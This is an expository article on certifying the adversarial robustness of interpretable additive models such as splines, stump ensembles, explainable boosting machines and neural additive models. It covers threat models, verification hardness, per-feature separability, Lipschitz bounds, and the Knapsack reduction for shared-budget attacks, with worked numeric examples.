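# Certified robustness of interpretable additive models, and what they give up in expressiveness

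## What are additive models and robustness certificates?

An additive model is a prediction rule that scores an input by adding up one function per feature. For an input x with d features, the score is

F(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gd(xd),

where c is a constant and gi depends on feature i and nothing else. A classifier of this kind outputs one class when F(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. A robustness certificate is a proof about a single decision: it establishes that no change to the input, within limits fixed in advance, would alter the class. The two topics meet because a computer can search an additive model for the worst change one feature at a time, which the layered structure of a deep neural network rules out.

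### Components, shape plots and interactions

Statisticians call the additive model a generalized additive model, or GAM. Each function gi is called a component, and its graph, called a shape plot, shows the feature's contribution to the score against the feature's value. In an invented loan model with three features and c = 0.3, an applicant's income contributes +0.9, a run of recent credit enquiries −0.7 and the age of the oldest account +0.2, so the score is 0.7 and the model approves the loan. Anyone with the three plots can redo that sum by hand. They can also read off what a different income would contribute, which is the same for every applicant with that income, whatever their other two features are.

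Adding 1 to g1 and subtracting 1 from g2 leaves F unchanged, so the heights of the curves have meaning only under a convention. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) follow the usual one, which shifts every component to average zero over the training data and adds the subtracted averages to the constant. A contribution of +0.9 then means 0.9 above that feature's average contribution.

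An interaction is a term that depends on two or more features and cannot be written as a sum of single-feature functions. The simplest example is the product x1·x2, where the effect of raising x1 depends on the value of x2. Purely additive models exclude interactions, which limits what they can express. A sparse additive model also sets most of its components to zero everywhere. If only ten of 500 features have a non-zero component, a reader has only ten plots to study.

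### Four families of additive model

The families below all share the formula above and differ in how they build the components.

The oldest form of additive model uses splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. Fang and colleagues credit the additive model to Hastie and Tibshirani in 1986. The pieces of a spline rarely go beyond degree three, so *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) treats cubic splines as the standard case.

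A stump ensemble is a sum of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump checks whether one feature reaches a threshold b and returns one of two numbers. Adding up the stumps that use the same feature gives a staircase with a step at each threshold, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write the whole ensemble as one staircase per feature in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. Stumps go back to the original AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm. Boosting adds weak rules one after another, each fitted to the mistakes of the sum so far. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that face detectors later used stumps because such a simple classifier runs in real time.

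Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use boosting to build an additive model. The algorithm takes the features in turn. For each one, it fits a small tree on that feature alone to the current model's remaining error, scales the tree down by a tiny learning rate, and adds it to that feature's component. Fang and colleagues trace the method to work by Lou and colleagues in 2012 and Nori and colleagues in 2019. They describe the usual trees as one or two splits deep, on a grid of at most a few hundred bins per feature, so a finished component is again a staircase, but a finer one. Some EBMs add terms for selected pairs of features, so they are not strictly additive.

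In a neural additive model (NAM), introduced by Agarwal and colleagues in 2021, each component is a small neural network with a single input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) defines a NAM by the same sum as above, with a network in place of each gi. If the networks use the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z, the graph of each component is a continuous line made of straight segments, possibly a great many.

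### Threat models

An adversarial change δ turns a correct decision on an input x into a wrong one on x + δ. Work on the subject began with image classifiers, where changes too slight for a person to notice were enough to make accurate networks misclassify images. Wang and colleagues point out that tree ensembles have the same weakness. Such changes need not come from an adversary, and Andriushchenko and Hein give worst-case measurement error as a second reason to care about robustness.

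Whether a model is robust depends on the threat model, which defines the changes that count. Most of the literature uses one of four threat models, each named after the norm that measures the size of the change δ.

| Threat model | Limit on the change | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Box, or ℓ∞ | No feature moves by more than ε | Move every feature by up to ε at once |
| ℓ2 ball | The straight-line distance moved is at most ε | Make one large move or many small ones |
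| ℓ1 ball | The moves, added up without their signs, total at most ε | Divide a fixed total among the features |
| ℓ0 | At most k features change | Set those k features to any allowed values |

In the box, moving one feature doesn't limit how far the attacker can move any other feature. The other three impose a shared budget across features, so a large move in one leaves less for the rest. This difference matters a great deal for additive models.

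The choice of threat model should depend on the application. An ℓ0 limit suits an attacker who can rewrite a few entries completely, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model robust within the ℓ∞ box can still be fooled by barely visible changes of another kind. Values of ε are also not comparable across threat models. Andriushchenko and Hein scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and test on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, using a box of ε = 0.3. The corners of that box lie at a straight-line distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the centre.

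### Margins and certificates

Write the true class as y = +1 or y = −1. The margin is then y·F(x), the distance of the score from the threshold at zero, positive when the decision is correct. Robustness is a statement about the smallest margin the attacker can reach:

G(x, y) = minimum of y·F(x + δ) over all allowed δ.

If G is positive, the decision is robust, and a proof that G is positive is a certificate. The loan applicant above has a margin of 0.7 if approval was the right decision. If the worst allowed change reduces that margin by 0.5, the remaining margin is 0.2 and a certificate exists. A reduction of 0.8 would flip the decision.

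Many failed attacks do not amount to a certificate, because an untried change to the input might still work. A verifier, meaning a program that looks for certificates, is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. It is complete if it also certifies every robust one. Researchers are reluctant to give up soundness. In the field's annual competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One entrant, SobolBox, works from sampled inputs, and its developer describes its findings of no violation as "high-confidence but unsound".

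Two percentages summarise a model's robustness on a test set. Robust test error is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate. Suppose a model gets 8 of 100 inputs wrong, an attack flips another 20, a sound verifier certifies 60, and 12 remain undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%, and robust test error is between 28% and 40%. This range narrows as further attacks raise the lower bound or further certificates reduce the upper one. A complete verifier leaves no input undecided, so the two percentages add up to 100.

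### Why exact verification of a neural network is hard

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and returns max(0, z). Suppose the input can be any point in a box. If z stays positive throughout the box, the unit outputs z, and if z stays negative, it outputs zero, so the unit is linear in both cases. If z changes sign somewhere in the box, the unit is undecided, and an exact verifier may have to treat its two states as separate cases. Fixing the state of every undecided unit makes the network linear, so the verifier can check each resulting case with linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them give up to 2^n cases.

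In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied their solver to prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. Splitting on every unit would give about 2 × 10^90 cases, but the solver proved several safety properties because it could leave most units unsplit during the search. The doubling of cases with each unit is therefore a worst case, which leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid it altogether.

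Almost certainly none can, for the problem is NP-complete: a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. Katz and colleagues argue this by building logic out of ReLU units. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where a clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − q computes "not q", and

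1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 if none is. Summing this expression over n clauses gives an output that reaches n exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether some allowed input drives the output that high could solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that the original proof had gaps. Inputs to a network are real numbers, and the extra units meant to hold each one close to 0 or 1 failed to do so. The proof also assumed that a counterexample, if one exists, has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange repaired both steps, then strengthened the result by showing that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below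 a fixed bound, so the difficulty comes from the number of units that can switch.

In practice, exact methods now work on networks with well over 300 units. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) obtained a complete proof for an image classifier from a competition benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that the networks in this benchmark have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the current practical limit at a few million neurons.

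### Two methods that scale further

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, which means that on some robust inputs it can only return "unknown". Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The lower end of a weighted sum combines positive weights with the lower ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights with the upper ends. If the final range for the margin stays above zero, the decision is certified. The ranges can be too wide because intervals don't record how quantities depend on one another. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 range over −1 to 1, and a network computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and then adds the results. The true total is 2·x1, between −2 and 2, but each intermediate value has the range −2 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. This slack compounds with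 depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted intervals for a tighter method in parts of a four-layer network, the output bounds moved by up to 5.6, and in a six-layer network by up to 792. The tighter method, CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries the bounds back to the input as linear functions, which preserves the dependence on x1 and x2. Its bounds still have some slack. For a unit whose z runs from −1 to 3, the upper line passes through 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one restores completeness but brings back the exponential worst case. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting.

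Randomized smoothing replaces the original classifier with a majority vote: it adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the most common class. A small shift in the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares cannot change much. With two classes, noise of standard deviation σ and a winning share of at least p, the majority holds for every input within a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that distance is 0.58. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so the number of units inside hardly matters, and in 2019 Andriushchenko and Hein called it the only certification method that scales. They also listed tight guarantees for norms other than ℓ2 as an open question. An ℓ2 guarantee can be weak when every feature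 may change at once: with 784 features, the largest box inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.58 lets each feature change by only ε = 0.02. Because p is estimated by sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability. Heavy noise also lowers accuracy. A majority vote over noisy copies is not generally additive, even when the original model is, so the certificate would not cover the classifier that the shape plots describe.

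### Three separate questions

Ease of certification, robustness and interpretability are separate properties, and a model can have some without the others. A single stump that approves any applicant with an income of 40,000 or more is easy to verify and to read, but verification quickly proves that it is fragile for an applicant on 40,001, because lowering that income by two units reverses the decision. A deep network may keep a comfortable margin around an input while every available verifier runs out of time on it, so it is robust there but uncertified. An additive model with 300 jagged components may be easy to certify even though nobody can keep all its plots in mind.

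Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) come close to merging the questions in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*. They state a theorem that additive structure, under a condition that makes the components unique, reduces certification to a lower-dimensional problem, and they conclude that interpretability "tightens certificates". The reduction affects how hard the proof is to find, but it does not make any margin larger or show whether a loan officer could follow the result.

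All three properties matter in credit scoring. A lender that turns someone down usually has to give reasons, applicants can adjust some of what they report, and an error in a credit file should not change an otherwise clear decision. Bassan and colleagues use FICO's HELOC data, which covers home-equity credit lines, in their work on neural additive models. In medicine, the changes are mostly unintentional, as when two laboratories return slightly different values for the same blood sample. A doctor may want assurance that the difference does not matter, and also a curve to compare with medical knowledge, since a risk that falls where it should rise points to a fault in the data.

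Malware detection comes closest to having a literal attacker, because malware writers edit their programs to evade detectors. They can often add or alter a few features freely, so ℓ0 is a more natural limit on their changes than a small box. An analyst deciding whether to quarantine a file also needs to see what raised its score. The 2026 verification competition included a malware benchmark with three neural networks, each taking about 4,000 inputs, and 50 properties, for a total of 150 instances to prove or refute.

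## Why is an additive model easier to certify than a deep network?

To certify a decision, a verifier has to find the smallest margin that any allowed change to the input can produce. In a deep network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the verifier has to search over all of them together. In an additive model, it can search one feature at a time, and this gives the exact minimum when each feature can vary independently within its own range.

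### The minimum splits by feature

Suppose the true class is +1, so that the margin equals the score F(x). (For class −1, the verifier looks for the highest score instead of the lowest.) Separability is the following equality. The minimum on the left runs over every δ in the box, and each minimum on the right runs over a single interval, from xi − ε to xi + ε:

min F(x + δ) = c + min g1(x1 + δ1) + … + min gd(xd + δd).

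The left side can't be smaller than the right, because at every point of the box each component is at least as high as its own minimum. It can't be larger either, because setting each feature to the value where its component is lowest gives an input whose score is exactly the right side. That input lies in the box, since a box limits each feature separately.

Andriushchenko and Hein use this equality to compute the exact robust test error of stump ensembles. Gokavarapu and colleagues cover additive models in general but state only an inequality, which is enough for soundness. If the total is zero or less, the combined input is a counterexample, so the verifier is also complete and never has to return "unknown".

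If each of 20 features has ten values worth checking, there are 10^20 combinations to check jointly but only 200 values to check separately. Checking features separately also works for boxes with a different limit for each feature, features that the attacker cannot change, and categorical features, where the minimum is taken over the allowed categories. With K classes and one additive score per class, the correct class's score minus a rival's is also additive, so Andriushchenko and Hein run the same calculation K − 1 times, once per rival, and take the smallest result.

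The proof works only if each term has its own feature and the limits on the features are independent. Otherwise, the sum of the separate minima is still a sound lower bound, but it may be far too low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with two terms that share a feature x2. When x2 = 0 the terms are −2 and 3, and when x2 = 1 they are 3 and −2. The score is 1 in both cases, but the separate minima add up to −4, because one occurs at x2 = 0 and the other at x2 = 1. Hidden units in an ordinary network also share inputs. So do trees with more than one split, for which Andriushchenko and Hein give only the lower bound because the exact problem is NP-hard. A threat model with a shared budget, such as an ℓ2 ball, breaks the independence condition.

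### A worked example

A component's worst-case drop is the most that its contribution to the margin can fall within the box. The smallest margin in the box is the original margin minus the sum of these drops. The table shows this calculation for an invented model with three features, for a smaller and a larger box.

| | Contribution at x | Drop, ε = 0.1 | Lowest value | Drop, ε = 0.15 | Lowest value |
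|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Feature 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

In the smaller box the margin never falls below 0.3, which certifies the decision. In the larger box the drops add up to more than the margin. The three feature values that produce these drops form an actual input, which the model scores at −0.2 and misclassifies.

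The prediction changes only if all three features change. The two largest drops total 1.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1, so someone who tested the features one or two at a time would find nothing wrong.

### Finding the lowest point of one component

The remaining step is to minimize a function of one variable over an interval, and the method depends on how the model builds its components.

If a component only rises or only falls across the interval, its lowest point is at one of the two ends. The largest drop in a linear component with slope w is ε·|w|. When every component is monotone, the worst input is a corner of the box. A box has 2^d corners, but the verifier only needs to check one, which it can find from the direction of each component.

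A cubic spline can also change direction inside the interval. Within one polynomial piece, its slope is quadratic, so it is zero at no more than two points unless the piece is flat. The verifier evaluates the component at those points, at the joins between pieces and at the two ends, and keeps the lowest value. Checking only the ends can miss the minimum. For example, t³ − 3t equals 0 at t = 0 and −1.125 at t = 1.5, but falls to −2 at t = 1. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the work grows in proportion to the number of joins.

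For a stump ensemble, the verifier sorts the thresholds inside the interval and scans them from left to right, keeping a running total of the steps and recording the lowest. Take a feature with value 0.50 and ε = 0.1, and suppose its component steps down by 0.3 at 0.42, up by 0.5 at 0.47, down by 0.4 at 0.55 and up by 0.2 at 0.58. Relative to its level at 0.40, the component is at −0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and 0 after the successive steps. At 0.50 it is 0.2, so the worst-case drop is 0.5, which the attacker achieves by moving the feature to 0.42. Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm first merges stumps that share a threshold. Otherwise it could record a total that includes only some of the stumps at that threshold, which no input produces.

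Verifying T stumps takes O(T log T) time per input because sorting is the slowest step. An EBM already stores each component as an ordered table of bins, so the verifier only needs to read the bins that overlap the interval.

Repeating the same scan for different values of ε gives the smallest change that flips a decision. As ε grows, the minimum margin changes only when the box reaches another threshold, so at most T values of ε need checking. Andriushchenko and Hein check them in ascending order, which takes O(T² log T) time. Since a larger box can never raise the minimum, a binary search over the sorted values would need only about log T runs of the scan. The minimum margin can also serve as a training target.

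### Why neural components are manageable

A NAM is a ReLU network, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. But the hardness proof described earlier uses one network input for each logical variable, while each component of a NAM has only one input.

A NAM with 20 components, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, has 1,280 units and up to 2^1280 cases if treated as an arbitrary network. But within each component, the weighted sum entering each unit is a straight-line function of a single feature, so it changes sign at most once as the feature moves along its interval. The 64 switching points divide the interval into at most 65 pieces. The component is linear on each piece, so its minimum is at a switching point or an end of the interval. All 20 components together have at most 1,300 pieces.

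Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, extend this method to deeper networks. Their algorithm was designed to examine ordinary networks along a line through the input space, but a NAM component has only one input, so the line covers its entire input space. The algorithm cuts the line wherever a first-layer unit switches. On each piece, the first layer's outputs are linear in the input, so the algorithm can cut the piece again in the same way wherever a second-layer unit switches. Two layers of 64 units give at most 65² = 4,225 pieces. For a fixed number of layers, the maximum number of pieces is polynomial in the width, and in practice the number is much smaller because most units do not switch along the line. The algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

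Depth can still make certification harder. A layer of two units can fold an interval in half, which doubles the number of linear pieces, so 30 such layers can produce about a billion pieces.

Bassan and colleagues use binary search to bound each component's minimum, instead of listing the component's pieces. Bound propagation first gives a range that must contain the minimum. A complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, then checks whether the component stays above the midpoint of that range throughout the interval. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit; otherwise, it becomes the new upper limit. Twelve queries shrink a range of width 4 to less than 0.001, and the searches for different components can run in parallel. Bassan and colleagues use the results to rank features by worst-case drop, but the lower limits also give a certificate whenever their sum, plus the constant, is positive.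 If the same sum with the upper limits is negative, the decision isn't robust. Otherwise, the search can keep halving the ranges, subject to the software's numerical tolerances and time limits.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that adding independent noise to every parameter of a general ReLU network doesn't guarantee fast exact verification in the worst case. The theorem does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for monotone networks or for networks with a fixed number of inputs. Each component of an additive model has a single input, and many are also monotone.

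A plot of a neural component drawn from samples can miss a narrow dip, so it cannot replace a bound. Bassan and colleagues tested this by replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced evaluations and using the results to select sets of features that were supposed to guarantee the decision when held fixed. Sampling cut the average time from 133 to 5 seconds on a credit dataset and from 318 to 7 seconds on HELOC, but only 31% of the selected sets on the credit dataset and 25% on HELOC passed a check with the verifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same problem in a collision-avoidance network, where a sampled plot missed a stretch of inputs on which the network's output changes from "weak left" to "strong left". For splines and staircases, a program can read the pieces directly from the model, so it does not need to sample.

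### One number per component

A cruder certificate needs only the steepness of each component. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If component gj has constant Lj, then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ L1·|δ1| + … + Ld·|δd| ≤ ‖(L1, …, Ld)‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The last step is Hölder's inequality, and the q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. For changes measured in the ℓp norm, F therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most the q-norm of (L1, …, Ld). The decision cannot change within a radius equal to the margin divided by this bound. In the worked example, the margin is 1.2 and the drops are consistent with Lipschitz constants of 4, 4 and 2.

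| Size of change | Constant of F | With L = (4, 4, 2) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Sum of the Lj | 10 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 6 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 | Largest Lj | 4 | 0.30 |

An attacker restricted to an ℓ∞ box can exploit every component's slope in full, so the bound depends on all the components' Lipschitz constants. With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to use the whole budget on the steepest component, so only the largest constant matters.

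This version handles shared budgets without further search and uses the same constants for every input, but its bound is less precise. For the box with ε = 0.1, it guarantees a remaining margin of 0.2, while the exact calculation gives 0.3. Constants that need to hold only near x are smaller, which narrows the gap.

If each Lj is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for its component, the dual norm of the vector of these constants is the smallest valid constant for F over the whole domain. This is because the features vary independently, so some input puts every component at or near its steepest point at the same time. The simplest bound for a deep network multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, and it can be far too large because the direction one layer stretches most may not line up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

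Lipschitz bounds do not help certify stump ensembles or EBMs, because their shape functions are step functions, which have no finite Lipschitz constant across a jump.

### From single inputs to average loss

Gokavarapu and colleagues turn the component constants into a guarantee about a whole population. Their concern is distribution shift, where the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in its training data. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance ρ, the smallest average distance that inputs must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the risk is the average penalty. If the loss has Lipschitz constant Lℓ as a function of the score, their bound is

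risk after the shift ≤ risk before the shift + ρ·Lℓ·(L1 + … + Ld).

Computing the bound requires no search over inputs, and its terms show which components contribute most. But the bound is often much looser than necessary, because Gokavarapu and colleagues sum the Lj even though they measure distance in the ℓ1 norm, for which the largest Lj is enough. With constants of 4, 4 and 2, a loss with Lℓ = 1 and a shift of 0.05, the sum limits the increase in risk to 0.5, while the maximum limits it to 0.2. When all d constants are equal, the sum is too large by a factor of d.

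They mistakenly add in their lemma that the sum is tight where the signs of the slopes align. The function x1 + … + xd has a slope of 1 in each coordinate, and an ℓ1 change of size 1 moves it by at most 1, but the sum of the constants is d. The sum is also larger than necessary in one of their examples, which has components α·x1 and β·(x3² − 1/3) on the interval from −1 to 1. They give the constant as |α| + 2|β|, but the larger of |α| and 2|β| is enough.

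The treatment of labels is a more serious problem. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs move but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. An applicant whose income falls therefore takes on the repayment odds of the lower income. A model that gives everyone the same positive score approves every loan. All its Lipschitz constants are zero, so the bound allows no increase in risk. But if everyone at one income repays and everyone at a slightly lower income defaults, a small shift that moves all applicants from the higher income to the lower makes every decision wrong. The proof fails here because it compares the losses at two inputs using the label from only one of them.

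The bound holds if each input keeps its label when it moves. Measurement error meets this condition, and so does an attacker who alters a loan application without altering the applicant's ability to repay. One of the paper's worked examples makes the same assumption. The loss on an input that moves a distance r can then rise by at most Lℓ times the constant of F times r, and the average loss over the population can rise by at most the same expression with ρ in place of r. Under this condition, the theorem is similar to the robustness certificate, but it assumes a limit on the average movement instead of on each input's movement.

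### Does a unique decomposition help?

Gokavarapu and colleagues argue that additive models are easier to certify because they are identifiable, meaning that only one set of components can represent a given model. They prove this for components that average zero under a reference distribution in which the features are independent and each varies over an interval. They conclude from this that identifiable models are certifiable.

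The certificate doesn't depend on the components being unique, however. Moving a constant from g2 to g1 raises the minimum of g1 and lowers the minimum of g2 by the same amount, so the sum of the minima is unchanged. Every worst-case drop and every Lipschitz constant is unchanged too. A verifier could measure each drop without knowing the components, by changing one feature in F and holding the others fixed.

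Uniqueness without separability doesn't make certification easy either. Suitable averaging rules can also make the decomposition of a model with interactions unique, but its terms still share features, so there may be no single input that minimises every term. The theorem therefore depends on separability, and centring the components only makes the plots easier to read.

A different kind of ambiguity does affect robustness. If features x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, the models x1 and 5·x1 − 4·x2 give identical scores on every training example. But if an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the worst-case drop in score is ε for the first model and 9ε for the second, because the attacker can move the two features apart. Both models are trivial to certify, but the second has a much smaller safety margin, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

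### Comparison with a trusted model over the whole domain

The separability proof holds for a box of any size, so Wei and colleagues use it to check a model over its entire input domain. They assume experts already have a reference model they regard as safe, such as an established credit score, a small decision tree inspected by engineers, or a version of a medical device approved by a regulator. The maximum deviation is the largest difference between the new model's output and the reference model's over all inputs the new model might receive. A robustness certificate is roughly the special case in which the reference is a constant and the inputs are those close to one example.

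When the reference is a decision tree, each leaf is a box on which the tree's output is constant. Within that box, the new model deviates most from the tree where its additive score is highest or lowest, and we can find both points by optimising each feature separately. A tree with eight leaves therefore requires 16 optimisations, and the computation for each grows linearly with the number of features. If the reference is also additive, so is the difference between the two scores, and two optimisations are enough.

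Wei and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2018, comparing a new model, an EBM without interactions, with a reference tree that had eight leaves. The tree had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on approved and denied applications) of 70.9%. EBMs on these data reached about 72%, so it was hard to tell from the averages where the models disagreed.

Among cases where the EBM favoured approval more than the tree did, the two models disagreed most about applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low probability of approval. The EBM could give them a high one if they had requested a preapproval, which carries a large positive weight, and their other features were favourable. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction here and treat the EBM's weight on preapproval as a risk.

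The expert might instead agree with the EBM. One leaf of the tree assigns a probability of 0.652 to a broad group of applicants. Within that group, the EBM deviated most for applicants with incomes of at most $28,500, properties worth $120,000, loans slightly above the property's value, and debt payments at 52% of income. A lower probability is reasonable for them, so the deviation shows how coarse the reference tree is. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the new model is unsafe.

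The search also found a probable fault in a model trained on census data to predict high incomes. As Wei and colleagues enlarged the region around the test examples, the worst-case value of the capital-losses feature settled between $1,598 and $1,759. The shape plot dips there, which is odd because people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. A person could have spotted the dip by reading every plot, but the optimisation located it directly.

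In these experiments, the maximum deviation for additive models was larger over regions around the test examples than over the test examples themselves, so ordinary testing had missed the worst cases. However, a box-shaped region can contain combinations of features that cannot occur. On the census data, some of the worst inputs were husbands recorded as female, which Wei and colleagues count as impossible if husbands are male by definition. Such inputs leave an upper bound valid but can make it too pessimistic, and the same applies to robustness certificates computed over a box.

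Tree ensembles show how much the additive structure helps. To evaluate a random forest, which averages many decision trees, a verifier has to choose one leaf from each tree such that all the chosen leaves overlap. With a hundred trees of ten leaves each, there are 10^100 possible selections before the overlap condition rules any out. Wei and colleagues search through partial selections and discard those whose upper bound on the deviation is no higher than the largest deviation found so far. They stopped each search after two hours and reported the bounds reached by then. The upper bounds were still useful because, on the census data, they fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging more trees smooths the model. But with more trees, it became harder to find actual inputs with a large deviation, which an expert would need to judge whether the disagreement matters. For the EBMs,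 the calculation returned both the exact maximum and the inputs that produce it.

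## Which guarantees stay hard to compute for an additive model?

When the threat model is not a box, the attacker divides a budget among the features, so the verifier has to find the most damaging division. Whether it can do this quickly depends on how much of the budget each change uses.

### Rewriting a few features

In the ℓ0 threat model, the attacker can change up to k features by any amount. A component's full-range drop is the most its contribution can fall over the feature's entire range. The attacker does best by changing the k features with the largest drops, so the verifier sorts the drops and subtracts the k largest from the margin. Wang and colleagues show that this gives the exact minimum in O(T + d log d) time for an ensemble of T stumps over d features.

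The three-feature model from the previous section has a margin of 1.2. Suppose its full-range drops are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Changing one feature leaves a margin of at least 0.2, so the decision is robust for k = 1. Changing the first two features can bring the margin to −0.4, so the decision is not robust for k = 2. The same sorted list of drops gives the smallest number of features that can flip the decision, which is two here.

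Wang and colleagues ran this check on ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist changes within a box. On a breast-cancer dataset, the robust test error was 10.94% for an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 but 95.62% when the attacker could rewrite a single feature. On a diabetes dataset, rewriting one feature was enough to make every test input fail. Image models did better because they spread their score over more features. The model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 5s had a robust test error of 4.50% with one changed pixel. These figures are exact because the method is complete.

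### Why a shared distance budget is hard

With an ℓ2 budget, changes to different features no longer use equal amounts of the budget. For example, if three features have components with one downward step each and the attacker has ε = 0.5, the squared distances the attacker moves the features can total at most 0.25.

| Feature | Distance to the step | Squared distance | Drop, model A | Drop, model B |
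|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The attacker's budget covers either features 1 and 2 together or feature 3 alone. In model A, the pair is better, with a total drop of 0.9, and an attacker who started with the largest single drop would miss it. In model B, feature 3 is better, but choosing the largest drop per unit of budget selects feature 1 first and leaves too little for feature 3. If the margin is 0.85, the attacker can flip model A's decision but not model B's.

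This is the Knapsack problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Each item has a weight wi and a value vi, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most C and is worth at least D. Wang and colleagues turn any such problem into a stump ensemble, for every p strictly between 0 and infinity:

1. Each item becomes a feature whose component falls by vi once the feature has moved a distance of wi^(1/p).
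2. The attacker's budget is ε = C^(1/p). An ℓp ball limits the sum of |δi|^p, and reaching step i uses wi of that sum, so the attacker can reach a set of steps exactly when the matching items weigh at most C.
3. The constant gives the original input a margin of D − ½. If the values are whole numbers, the margin becomes negative exactly when the selected items are worth at least D.

Wang and colleagues use a margin of D, which puts a selection worth exactly D on the decision threshold. Using D − ½ instead removes this ambiguity. For p = 2 the distances are square roots, which a computer must round. If the weights are whole numbers, rounding finely enough and raising the budget from C to C + ½ leaves the answer unchanged.

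A fast, complete verifier would therefore solve Knapsack quickly. The argument also holds for continuous components, since a sufficiently steep ramp works as well as a step. So exact ℓ2 certification is also hard for splines and NAMs, even if each component has only a few pieces.

Both the sum and the shared budget are needed to make the problem hard. A linear model has a shared budget but no steps, and its worst-case drop in an ℓ2 ball is ε times the ℓ2 norm of its slopes. A single decision tree has steps but no sum. Each leaf covers a box, so Wang and colleagues can certify the tree in linear time, for any p, by measuring the distance from the input to each box with the wrong label.

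### A sound approximation for stump ensembles

Knapsack is one of the milder NP-complete problems. It is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and dynamic programming solves it quickly on a coarse grid. Wang and colleagues adapt this method by dividing the attacker's budget into P small units. Their program goes through the features in turn and records, for each amount of budget, the lowest score the attacker could have reached so far. To add a feature, it tries each way of splitting the budget between the new feature and the earlier ones:

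lowest score with budget a = minimum over b of (lowest earlier score with budget a − b + 1) + (lowest value of the new component with budget b).

The extra unit makes the method sound because a real attack may divide the budget between two grid values, so the program rounds both parts up. The bound can therefore be too low but never too high. The units measure distance for an ℓ1 ball and squared distance for an ℓ2 ball, since those are the quantities that add up across features.

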